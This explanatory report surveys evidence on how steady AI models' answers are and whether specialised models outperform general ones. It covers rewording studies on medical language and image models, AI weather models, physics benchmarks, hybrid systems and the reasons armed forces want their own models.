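The study found that UltraMedical and the general model carried information about jargon in largely the same parts, but UltraMedical gave more weight to the parts that favoured the answer "jargon". Reducing that weight closed the gap with the general model. UltraMedical was also more often wrong when it was confident, which matters if doctors use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

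### Sixteen models and 1,761 rewordings

Alkaeed and colleagues directly tested whether medical models are steadier. They gave their 1,761 verified rewordings to seven general and nine medical models, all open-weight, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the 200 original questions came from the exam set MedQA and half from DiagnosisQA, on which most of the models scored higher. Every question had five options, and their order never changed.

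On average, a rewording changed a model's answer 7% to 17% of the time. On 15% to 37% of the questions, depending on the model, whether the answer was right depended on the wording (the worst-case instability). Stability is not enough, because the steadiest model by this measure, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, answered only 29% of the MedQA questions correctly, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The least steady model, the medical version of Qwen 3, was the most accurate at 72%.

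Alkaeed and colleagues compared the flip rates of medical and general models in seven pairs, each matched by family and size. In the table, a plus sign means the medical model changed its answer more often.

| General and medical model | Accuracy on MedQA, general → medical | Flip rate on DiagnosisQA, difference in points | Flip rate on MedQA, difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 and MedQwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 29% → 29% | +0.9 | +2.6 |
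| Qwen 2.5 and MedQwen 2.5, 3 billion | 40% → 40% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 and MedLLaMA 3.2, 3 billion | 54% → 55% | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 and MedQwen 2.5, 7 billion | 49% → 52% | −1.3 | +5.2 |
| Mistral and BioMistral, 7 billion | 38% → 36% | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 and MedLLaMA 3, 8 billion | 66% → 51% | +2.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen 3 and Qwen 3 Biomedical, 8 billion | 56% → 72% | −1.0 | +3.9 |

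Only one of the 14 differences is statistically significant: MedQwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters was 5.2 points less steady than its general counterpart. Even that result is weak evidence, because if medical training made no difference, 14 independent tests would have about an even chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%), and Alkaeed and colleagues did not adjust for the number of tests.

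That doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally steady. Each comparison used about 100 questions, and the effect sizes in the paper imply a margin of error of about four to seven points for most pairs. With flip rates this low, a medical model could flip a third less often than its partner and the test could miss it. On MedQA, the medical models flipped more often in six of the seven comparisons, and by 2.5 points on average across all seven, but a split that uneven could be due to chance. On DiagnosisQA, the average difference was close to zero.

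Some of the pairs are also poor matches. The 3-billion-parameter MedQwen 2.5 had the same accuracy, confidence and worst-case instability as the general version on both sets, so its medical training seems to have changed very little. MedLLaMA 3, like MediChat, appears to come from an older Llama than the one it was compared with.

The different types of rewording affected both kinds of model in similar ways. Asking the question from a different angle caused among the largest numbers of changes, as did replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, especially on MedQA. Expanding an abbreviation or switching between active and passive sentences usually had less effect. The sensitivity to everyday terms is a problem for medical chatbots that serve both patients and doctors, because the two groups describe the same symptoms in different words.

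Compressing a model to run it locally can make it less steady. To save memory, the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, as many people do on ordinary computers. When they repeated the test with eight of the models at full precision, Llama 3.1's worst-case instability on DiagnosisQA was 12%, compared with 20% for the compressed version. MedQwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters showed the same eight-point difference. On MedQA, however, compression made the general Qwen 2.5 seven points steadier. The effect of compression was sometimes as large as the differences between specialised and general models, so a hospital needs to test the exact version it will run.

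All the questions were multiple-choice, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Alkaeed and colleagues wanted to include Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 but could not get access. The study therefore gives good evidence that medical fine-tuning doesn't reliably steady a small open-weight model, but it gives very little evidence about large commercial models.

### Medical images

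Specialisation also shows no consistent benefit in models that read images as well as text. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) tested the general models Gemma 3 and LLaVA and their medical counterparts, MedGemma and LLaVA-Med, all with 4 to 7 billion parameters. For each of four diseases (brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and breast cancer), the models examined 100 images, half of which showed the disease, and answered twelve versions of the question.

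For pneumonia, reversing the two options raised MedGemma's accuracy from 56% to 75%. The published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms) are enough to calculate how many of the 50 pneumonia X-rays each model identified when it had to answer in one word.

| Question | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A) Pneumonia B) No pneumonia" | 49 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
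| "A) No pneumonia B) Pneumonia" | 50 | 25 | 39 | 0 |
| Does the image contain pneumonia? | 7 | 22 | 26 | 50 |

MedGemma found four times as many cases when "Pneumonia" was the second option as when it was the first. Gemma 3 hardly changed when the options were swapped, but only because it called nearly every X-ray pneumonia, including most of the healthy ones. When given the direct question, Gemma 3 declined to answer 84% of the time. Medical training made MedGemma better at classifying these images, but it didn't make its answers steady.

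LLaVA-Med answered "no pneumonia" for every image when it had to choose between two options and "yes" for every image when asked directly. Its accuracy was exactly 50% under every version of the question because half of the patients had pneumonia. This made the model look stable even though its answers had changed completely.

On brain tumours, the easiest of the four tasks, the medical version was better in one pair and worse in the other. MedGemma's F1 score was 83%, compared with 70% for Gemma, but LLaVA-Med scored 25%, compared with 66% for LLaVA. LLaVA-Med is from an earlier generation than the LLaVA model tested, which may explain some of that gap. On skin and breast cancer, most of the models did little better than guessing, so those results are little help in judging the benefits of specialising.

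### Small local models and older clinical ones

Clinics without a fast internet connection may have to use a small model. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) ran four general models and one medical model, all small, on an ordinary computer. Each model answered 200 questions from each of three medical question sets, with every question asked in five styles, including formal, simplified and role-play.

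Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, was the most consistent. On MedQA, an average of 89% of its answers to a question matched its most common one. But it answered only 40% of the questions correctly, and it gave the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of the 200. Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 78%, but more accurate, at 49%. Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 learned stable mistakes from the larger model it was trained to imitate. That is possible, but the study didn't test it, and Llama 3.2 was also trained partly this way.

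The medical model, Meditron-7B, did worst. On PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe, it failed to give a valid answer 99% of the time. On MedQA, its accuracy was 4% with the original prompt and between 26.5% and 30.5% with the four reworded prompts. Meditron's developers trained it to continue medical text but not to follow instructions, so these results show a failure to answer in the required form, not necessarily a lack of medical knowledge. Hariprasad didn't test Llama 2, the model Meditron was built from, so the experiment can't show whether medical training made Meditron more or less steady.

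Hariprasad also reports that telling a model to act as a physician lowers accuracy across all the models, but this doesn't fit the results. Phi-3 Mini's score on MedQA did fall, from 48% with the bare question to 26.5% with the physician prompt. But Llama 3.2 scored 47% on MedQA with the physician prompt, within a point of its best prompt style, and on PubMedQA it scored highest with that prompt.

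The evidence on older clinical models is too weak to show whether they are steadier. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) compared GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with three medical models, ClinicalBERT, BioBERT and BioLlama3, on 100 exam questions. Changes to sentence structure lowered the share of valid responses by about five or six percentage points for all five models. But a valid response isn't necessarily correct, and ClinicalBERT and BioBERT aren't designed to write answers. Some of the edits also changed the meaning. For example, the paper treats "stethoscope" as a synonym for "auscultation", which means listening to the sounds of the body.

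### Whether specialists are better at medicine

Stability is of little use if the answers are worse, so the choice also depends on which kind of model answers medical questions better. The comparisons below measure the quality of answers, not how they change when a question is reworded.

In early 2023, there was good evidence for specialised models. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with only 345 million parameters, trained on clinical text, clearly beat much larger general models that were only prompted. Later that year, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft presented Medprompt, a method for prompting GPT-4. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes how the method picks worked examples that suit each question, has the model write out its reasoning, and shuffles the answer options several times before combining the results. With Medprompt, GPT-4 matched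 or beat medically fine-tuned models on standard tests. The shuffling also corrects one form of brittleness by averaging out the model's bias towards options in certain positions.

By 2026 the dispute had moved to commercial products, and two studies reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the first, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at the medical centre NYU Langone. The second is the study by Feng and colleagues.

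| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Medical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Real questions from doctors | 100, from an organisation's ChatGPT system | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Doctors who graded the answers | 12, at one institution | 149, in 36 states |
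| How they graded | Scored each answer by itself | Chose between two answers |
| Better answers | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the real questions came from users of the kind of product that performed better. Doctors may ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different things, so both results could be right for their own users.

In the second study, OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. GPT-5.5's answers were usually the shorter of the two, and graders tended to prefer longer ones. OpenEvidence's advantage shrank to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, which suggests that some of it came from the choice of questions.

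Both studies have problems with their independence or design. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the doctors, although the researchers have no ties to the company. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. The NYU team also used 500 questions from public benchmarks, which the general models may have seen in training, and had AI models grade the answers. OpenEvidence accused the team of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the team had earlier asked for access to the company's system to build a rival product. Oermann stands by the study and says the team followed the disclosure rules. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who wasn't involved, told Spichak that the real questions were the most convincing part of the study, but that doctors might prefer general models because those models write more fluently.

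A newer benchmark gives specialised models some support. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models and two medical systems on Chinese-language material. The medical systems Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence came first and second overall, scoring 0.563 and 0.449 out of 1, with the general model Kimi-K3 just behind at 0.446. But rankings varied by task, and OpenEvidence came seventh on cases that stated the clinical question and first on laboratory reports where the model had to spot the problem itself. All ten models answered at least 311 of 319 guideline questions correctly, so knowledge of the guidelines no longer separates them. Zhao and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about medical systems in general from two examples.

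Smaller medical models have a mixed record against large general ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general models consistently did better, with GPT-5.2 scoring highest at 39.2%. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that only one medical model, MedGemma with 27 billion parameters, often ranked near the top. The models in such tests differ in age and size as well as training, so these results don't show that medical fine-tuning is useless. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) made a fairer comparison by testing medical models against the general models they came from, using questions about scientific articles, and found a significant difference in only one pair.

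Specialised models do best on tasks close to their training. In *MEDSYN* (2026), a benchmark of complex cases, medical models averaged 64% in heart and lung medicine, compared with 60% for commercial general models, but this was one of eight specialties. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but it scored 82% on writing treatment plans, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96%.

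The clearest advantage of specialised models is their cost. MedGemma's developers report that it outperformed much larger general models on medical images, and that its 4-billion-parameter version needed about one five-hundredth of the computing cost of the most expensive model they compared it with. A hospital could therefore put hundreds of wordings of a question to the small model for the price of asking the large one once, and find unstable answers before a doctor relies on them. This would not catch every error, because a model can repeat the same mistake across wordings, as Gemma 2 did.

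## Models built for scientific data

Typos and paraphrases don't affect a model that takes measurements instead of sentences, but such models have other weaknesses and can respond too little to a change that matters. AI weather models in general don't reproduce the way tiny disturbances grow in the real atmosphere, although Google DeepMind's now predicts hurricanes about a day further ahead than earlier systems. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, solved 49 out of 50 physics research calculations posed in words and equations, but nobody tested whether rewording them would change its answers.

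### Numbers in fixed places

A weather model receives numbers in fixed positions, so that one position might always hold the air temperature at a certain height above Paris. A molecular model receives a list of atoms and often their coordinates. As with the hospital form in the previous section, there is only one way to enter a given value. (Pasting numbers into a chatbot, as in the gene-table study described earlier, doesn't have this advantage, because the model still receives tokens and a request in words.)

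Scientific data can still change in ways that shouldn't matter, as well as in ways that should.

| Change to the input | Effect in nature | What a good model does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn a whole molecule on its side | None | Predicts the same energy |
| Describe the same air flow on a finer grid | None | Gives nearly the same forecast |
| Replace the parts of a protein that hold a drug in place | The drug may no longer bind there | Moves the drug or becomes less confident |
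| Warm the sea beneath a storm | The storm may strengthen | Forecasts stronger winds |

The changes in the first two rows are the scientific equivalent of edits that preserve meaning. Developers can sometimes design a model so that such changes can't affect it. Suppose one atom is at (0, 0) and another is at (3, 4), 5 units away. After a quarter turn, the second atom is at (−4, 3), still 5 units from the first. A model that receives only distances therefore can't be affected by the turn. It also can't distinguish a molecule from its mirror image, a difference that can matter greatly for a drug, so a design that removes one kind of brittleness can also remove useful information.

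The third row suggests a test for models that predict where a small molecule attaches to a protein. A tester replaces the amino acids lining the binding pocket with ones that can't hold the molecule. If the model still puts the molecule in exactly the same place with the same confidence, it is probably relying on a familiar pairing from its training data, so a low flip rate would be a bad sign in this test.

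### How a weather model works

Traditional weather models use supercomputers to solve the equations of moving air and heat. DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) presented it in the journal *Nature*. It works as follows:

1. The model receives the current state of the atmosphere and an earlier one. Each state covers a global grid with points about 28 km apart, which makes roughly a million points. At each point there are six quantities at 13 heights and six more at the surface, or 84 numbers (6 × 13 + 6). One state therefore contains about 87 million numbers.
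2. A neural network predicts the state six hours later. It also predicts where any cyclones will be, how strong they will be and how far their winds will extend.
3. The predicted atmosphere becomes the input for the next step. Sixty such steps give a 15-day forecast.
4. The software repeats the process with random changes inside the network to produce up to 1,000 scenarios. If 300 of them bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the estimated probability is 30%.

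According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the developers trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. During training, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and the software compares them with the actual value, y:

score = ½ × (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ × |x₁ − x₂|

Lower scores are better. If the wind was 50 knots, forecasts of 45 and 55 score 0, while two forecasts of 60 score 10. The second term stops the network from making all its scenarios identical when the outcome is uncertain. Spreading the forecasts very widely doesn't improve the score, because both would then often land far from the truth on the same side. Forecasts of 90 and 100, for example, score 40.

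The software calculates this score separately for each quantity and place. In the published reviews of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a referee therefore worried that the scenarios could be right at every point but physically inconsistent as a whole, for example with strong winds around a storm whose central pressure is too high for such winds.

### Better hurricane forecasts

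DeepMind reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that previously took about a decade. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025 and in 2026 added DeepMind's to some of the blended forecasts that guide its staff, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

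In October 2026 the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted south-eastern Louisiana. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the hurricane expert Michael Lowry, a former adviser to the center, called it the best-performing computer model forecasters had ever seen. One storm is weak evidence, but results over several seasons also favour the model.

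Some Hurricane Center staff co-wrote the paper, so an outside test is useful. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the insurer AXA and French research institutes, compared AI models with the main European physics-based ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points). One of the AI models was FGN, which uses the same DeepMind method as the hurricane model. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability than the ensemble did to the places where the storm went. The comparison left out 12 other storms because at least one model produced too few usable tracks, but FGN detected storms more often than the ensemble (79% against 66%).

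The same study partly addresses the referee's concern. After the researchers corrected for errors in the strength of wind and pressure, FGN reproduced the relationship between the two. But its peak winds were too weak, and the physics-based ensemble was closer to the reference. This weakness may not fully apply to the hurricane model, which predicts storm strength in a separate output trained on historical storm records.

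These results complicate the case for specialisation. DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones is specialised compared with a chatbot, but broad by the standards of weather forecasting. Forecasters used to rely on global models for a storm's path and on detailed regional models for its strength. WeatherNext Cyclones covers the whole world on a much coarser grid than the regional models, yet it beat a leading regional hurricane model at predicting strength too. DeepMind says it doesn't fully understand why such a coarse grid works so well.

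Forecasters still don't rely on any one model. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told eNCA that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one forecast to the next. A flip isn't necessarily a sign of brittleness, because new measurements arrive between forecasts and may justify the change. To tell whether they do, one has to know how much the real storm's future depended on the conditions they measured.

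### When small changes should matter

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small change in today's weather can lead to very different weather later. A weather model that always gave the same forecast after a small change to its input would be wrong. The right test is whether its forecasts diverge from each other as quickly as they would in nature.

People often use "butterfly effect" to mean any sensitivity of this kind, but meteorologists also use it for a stronger effect, in which smaller disturbances grow faster at first. If errors doubled every day whatever their size, making the initial measurements 1,000 times more accurate would extend useful forecasts by about ten days (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and doing so again would add ten more, without limit. But if smaller errors grow faster, each improvement adds less time. If the first halving of the error added one day, the next half a day, the next a quarter,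 and so on, no number of improvements could add more than two days.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI weather models for the butterfly effect. In physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models trained on standard weather data, disturbances grew at about the same rate whatever their size, so the models' sensitivity to their starting point differed from the atmosphere's.

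The researchers also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. A physics-based program can't do this for long, because reversing processes such as friction makes tiny errors grow rapidly. But one of the AI models produced useful "backcasts" for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts, so what it had learned was easier to reverse than the real atmosphere.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which leave out small and fast processes such as the growth of individual clouds. They tested this on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. All 12 networks had the same design, but some were trained only on the slow variables at long intervals, while others were trained on more of the system. With complete data, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times worse.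 This is good causal evidence for the simplified system, because the researchers controlled each network's training data.

They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, a real weather model with versions that use different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version showed more butterfly-like growth but was useful for only 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker because the one-hour version needs 48 steps to cover two days, and each step can add error. The researchers also found that it produced small-scale variation barely present in its training data, so some of the rapid growth may be an artefact.

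*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four newer models designed to produce many scenarios, and concludes that they also fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence is clearest for NeuralGCM, which combines physics equations with a neural network. At a scale of about 400 km, its scenarios started with less than a tenth of the variation of the European physics-based ensemble and didn't catch up. The other three models started with about as much variation as that ensemble, where variation had already levelled off, so this comparison gave them little chance to show rapid growth. The evidence is also limited because all the forecasts began on the same day in June 2021.

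A missing butterfly effect is therefore partly an advantage. By ignoring fast, small processes, AI models avoid errors that would spoil their forecasts of large weather systems. But they may also underestimate how uncertain a forecast is. Forecasters can check for this by looking at every time a model gave, say, a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds. If such winds followed 60% of the time, the model put too much probability on the storm missing. Chalumeau and colleagues found errors in the spread of the AI models' scenarios but didn't trace these errors to the butterfly effect.

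### Weather without precedent

A storm stronger than any in the training data is an example of distribution shift. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list the failure to predict such unprecedented extremes, which researchers call grey swans, among the known weaknesses of AI weather models. They cite a 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, which found that physics-based models outperform AI forecasts of record-breaking extremes. Physics-based models use equations for moving air that still apply when winds reach record strength, whereas a neural network has to extrapolate beyond its training examples.

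AI models can sometimes predict a rainstorm that is unprecedented in one region by learning from similar storms elsewhere, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that they do this. An event is therefore hardest to predict when the data contain nothing like it from any region.

The newer results on hurricanes are consistent with the older failures. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that much of the earlier evidence came from models that give a single forecast, whereas the models they tested produce many. The storms they studied were dangerous, but few can have been unlike any earlier storm. Even these newer models had more trouble with a storm's peak winds, its most extreme part, than with its path.

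### Building in physical laws

One way to help a model with unfamiliar conditions is to penalise it during training when it breaks a known law:

loss = data error + λ × violation of the equations

Suppose that 10 litres of water per second flow into a pipe that splits into two branches. Imperfect sensors report 6.3 litres per second in one branch and 4.1 in the other, which adds up to 10.4. Let a and b be the model's estimates for the two branches:

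loss = (a − 6.3)² + (b − 4.1)² + λ × (a + b − 10)²

The table shows the estimates that minimise this loss.

| λ | First branch | Second branch | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.30 | 4.10 | 10.40 |
| 1 | 6.17 | 3.97 | 10.13 |
| 10 | 6.11 | 3.91 | 10.02 |

A larger λ brings the total closer to 10 but never exactly to 10. Developers can instead guarantee a total of 10 by having the model predict only a and calculating b as 10 − a. Either method helps filter out sensor errors that contradict the law. But estimates of 9 and 1 also add up to 10, so estimates can satisfy the law and still be wrong. If the pipe leaks, the law as written is wrong, and a high λ makes the estimates worse.

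*Tianmu-TC* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cyclone model with physical constraints outperformed both single-forecast and ensemble competitors. This doesn't show that the constraints were responsible, because the systems can differ in many other ways.

NeuralGCM shows that building physics into an AI model can fix one problem without fixing another. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it was the only one of the four AI models that moved energy from small weather systems to large ones as expected, but it also most clearly failed to reproduce the growth of small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether forecasters should want a fully realistic model if it predicts next week's weather less well. Many traditional models leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computing power to simulate and hardly affect the weather. The small processes missing from AI models' training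 data matter much more, especially for long-term climate projections.

### What the National Academies recommend

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a report on the Department of Energy's use of foundation models. These are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report's chapter *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025) warns that fine-tuning them for scientific problems is often expensive and "brittle", and that performance falls when the field of application or the mesh changes. The chapter cites another study for this and gives no figures.

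A mesh is the set of points at which a simulation calculates its values. Suppose the temperature along a metal bar rises by 2 °C per centimetre, and a model learns to estimate the slope from the difference between neighbouring points. With points one centimetre apart, the difference is 2 °C. With points half a centimetre apart, it is 1 °C, and a model that doesn't account for the spacing will estimate half the true slope. The bar hasn't changed, so this is brittleness in the strict sense, and it can affect a specialised model that has never processed text.

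The National Academies call for three kinds of check:

- **Verification** asks whether the software works as intended and obeys physical laws, for example on different meshes.
- **Validation** compares its predictions with experiments and trusted simulations.
- **Uncertainty quantification** asks whether its error margins are honest. If a model gives 90% ranges for 100 temperatures, about 90 of the true values should fall inside them.

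Each check can miss errors that another would catch. For example, a reactor model might conserve energy on every mesh but use the wrong thermal conductivity for a material, in which case it would pass verification but fail validation.

For equipment such as a fusion reactor, the report recommends testing a model first in a simulator, then with the real control hardware, and then in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions that nobody carries out. Operators should also have a simpler, certified controller to fall back on. Any change to the model, its data or its operating conditions should lead to new tests. A model that fails in some conditions can still be useful if its owners restrict it to conditions in which it has passed.

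Commercial models fit this scheme badly because companies often keep the weights secret and can change a hosted model without notice. A laboratory can avoid unannounced changes by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model, whether specialised or general-purpose.

### Chatbots in nuclear research

In 2025, general-purpose models could help with several research tasks in nuclear engineering, though such evidence ages quickly. On 1 May that year, 14 teams at Oak Ridge National Laboratory spent the day using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems in fission and fusion. Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* that the models were good at summarising research, finding gaps in it and planning projects. One team produced a complete experimental programme with a budget. Another used AI-generated code to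 predict how materials degrade, and the predictions explained at least 90% of the variation in the data.

The models did worse on details. They got some physical values and citations wrong, and no team ended the day with code ready for use. They also couldn't produce working input files for SCALE and MCNP, two programs that nuclear engineers use to simulate radiation and reactors. Access to both programs is restricted, so the models had probably seen few examples. Other failures came from paywalled papers and missing data, which a better model wouldn't fix by itself.

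The workshop teams didn't measure brittleness, since nobody systematically reworded the prompts and compared the answers. Almeldein and colleagues say that success depended on experts writing the prompts. That suggests wording mattered, but experts also know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Almeldein and colleagues call for nuclear-specific data and specialised models, which might well help with restricted software, but the teams didn't compare a nuclear model with a general one.

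National laboratories are already using commercial models instead of waiting for specialised ones. *Exemplar Use Cases of Foundation Models* (2025), another chapter of the National Academies' report, cites the collaboration between Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI as an example of how the government can benefit from commercial progress. The chapter also says that experts don't yet consider such models reliable enough for urgent national security decisions with serious consequences. The collaboration is evidence that scientists find commercial models useful, but it reveals little about how steady the models' answers are.

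### Astra's 49 out of 50

Commercial models have improved a great deal since the Oak Ridge workshop. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics. Each agent was a language model with software that let it use tools, such as a programming environment. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The table shows how many each agent solved.

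| Model | With web search | Without web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 per problem with web search. The one problem it missed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved that one either. The researchers first marked several of its other answers wrong, but then found mistakes in the human solutions and concluded that Astra was right. Some of the problems required numerical simulations, so the workshop's complaints about poor code are probably out of date for the best models, though its complaints about restricted software and data may still apply.

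Each agent attempted the set only once. Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, so its true success rate on similar problems could be as low as about 89%. Each problem also had only one wording, which matters more for brittleness. The test therefore shows that Astra is very accurate, but not whether a typo or a paraphrase would change its answers. Its high accuracy does limit how much such changes could have hurt its results on these problems, unless the researchers' wordings happened to suit it unusually well.

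The test does show whether models account for changes that matter, because many of the problems are altered versions of published ones. One is based on a paper about a five-dimensional space but asks about four dimensions. Gemini and GLM found the paper and used its formulas without adapting them. Opus made a subtler mistake of the same kind on another problem, using starting values from a related paper instead of those in the question. It didn't make that mistake without web search. Access to a source can lead a model to solve the published problem instead of the one it was given, much as programming models did when someone replaced "max" with "min".

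*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this more systematically by asking five models to derive 63 published physics results and to solve 43 problems in which one condition behind a published result had been changed. A solution counted only if every part was right. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Published results, no tools | Changed conditions, no tools | Changed conditions, with tools |
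| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65% | 56% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 19% | 40% |

The GPT model did at least as well when the conditions changed, while Qwen did far worse. The two sets contain different problems, so the gap doesn't only measure how well a model adapts. But if the changed problems were simply harder, GPT's score would probably have fallen too. The weaker models most likely relied more on familiar derivations.

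Neither benchmark included a language model specialised in physics, so they can't show whether specialisation would help. They do show that a broad commercial model can excel at specialised calculations. That doesn't justify replacing a weather model with a chatbot, because Astra's problems were short texts with definite answers, whereas a weather model has to turn 87 million numbers into a forecast every six hours of simulated time.

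### General models that call specialised ones

In a hybrid system, the user asks a question in ordinary language, and a general-purpose model chooses a specialised model or simulation, fills in its inputs and explains the result. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for example, AI agents run fusion simulations on two of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to the National Academies, but the simulations still calculate the physics.

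In the PHYRD results, when models had tools for algebra and for looking things up, their calculation errors on the changed problems fell from 123 to 67, but their conceptual errors stayed at about the same level. This suggests that dividing the work between a model and its tools can reduce calculation errors, but doesn't help when the model chooses the wrong calculation.

Brittleness can return when a general language model converts a user's words into numbers for a simulation, as it can when a language model fills in a hospital form. Suppose an engineer asks about a reactor whose coolant is "at 290 degrees", meaning Celsius, and the simulation requires kelvin, so the correct input is 563. If an odd phrasing leads the general model to enter 290, the simulation will give accurate results for a reactor with coolant at 17 °C. A physical constraint inside the simulation won't catch the mistake,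 because water at 17 °C is physically possible.

A simple program can reject any coolant temperature outside the reactor's normal range, which would stop this error but not a slip from 563 to 573. It is safer to show the engineer the completed inputs, with their units, before the simulation starts. Testers can also check the two parts separately. They can reword the request many times to see whether the inputs change, and run the simulation on cases with known answers.

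## Specialised models for defence and cybersecurity

Armed forces have good reasons to want their own AI models, but most have little to do with brittleness. A small military model can work without a network, and an army that holds a copy can control its data and decide when the model changes. Two comparisons of military models with GPT-5 did not establish whether the military models cope better with reworded or garbled input. In cybersecurity, the most impressive results come from large general-purpose models, while detectors trained only to find software flaws have failed when researchers rewrote the code without changing what it does.

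### Why armies want their own models

Supporters of military models make four main arguments.

| Argument | What would meet the need |
| --- | --- |
| Commercial models are unreliable when the input is unusual or hostile | A model that gives steadier answers |
| Soldiers can lose their network connection | Any model small enough to run on their own equipment |
| A supplier can change or withdraw a hosted model | Any model of which the army holds a copy |
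| Someone may have tampered with public training data | A model trained only on data of known origin |

Only the argument about unusual input concerns brittleness. As in medicine, an ordinary open-weight model would already solve the problems of lost connections and unreliable suppliers.

The need to work offline is probably the strongest of the four. GPT, Claude and Gemini run in data centres, and an enemy can jam the connection or attack the building. In March 2026, Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* quoted Sherman Williams, an investor in defence start-ups, who argued that a model "85% as capable" that runs at the front beats GPT-5 in a data centre soldiers can't reach. The 85% figure is only illustrative. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, argued similarly for models that run on a laptop in Defense One's *For DOD, the future of large language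 models is smaller*. Both men would profit if the Pentagon agreed, but the problem they describe is real. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon limits its models to the cloud, partly so that nobody can build them into weapons.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic drew attention to how much control the military has over the AI models it uses. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering, worried that the military depended on a supplier that might cut off access during an operation. Jason Rathje of webAI, which sells AI to the public sector, told Defense One that defence organisations want control over the model, the data and the computers it runs on. Control over model versions helps indirectly with brittleness, because test results stay valid only while the model stays the same.

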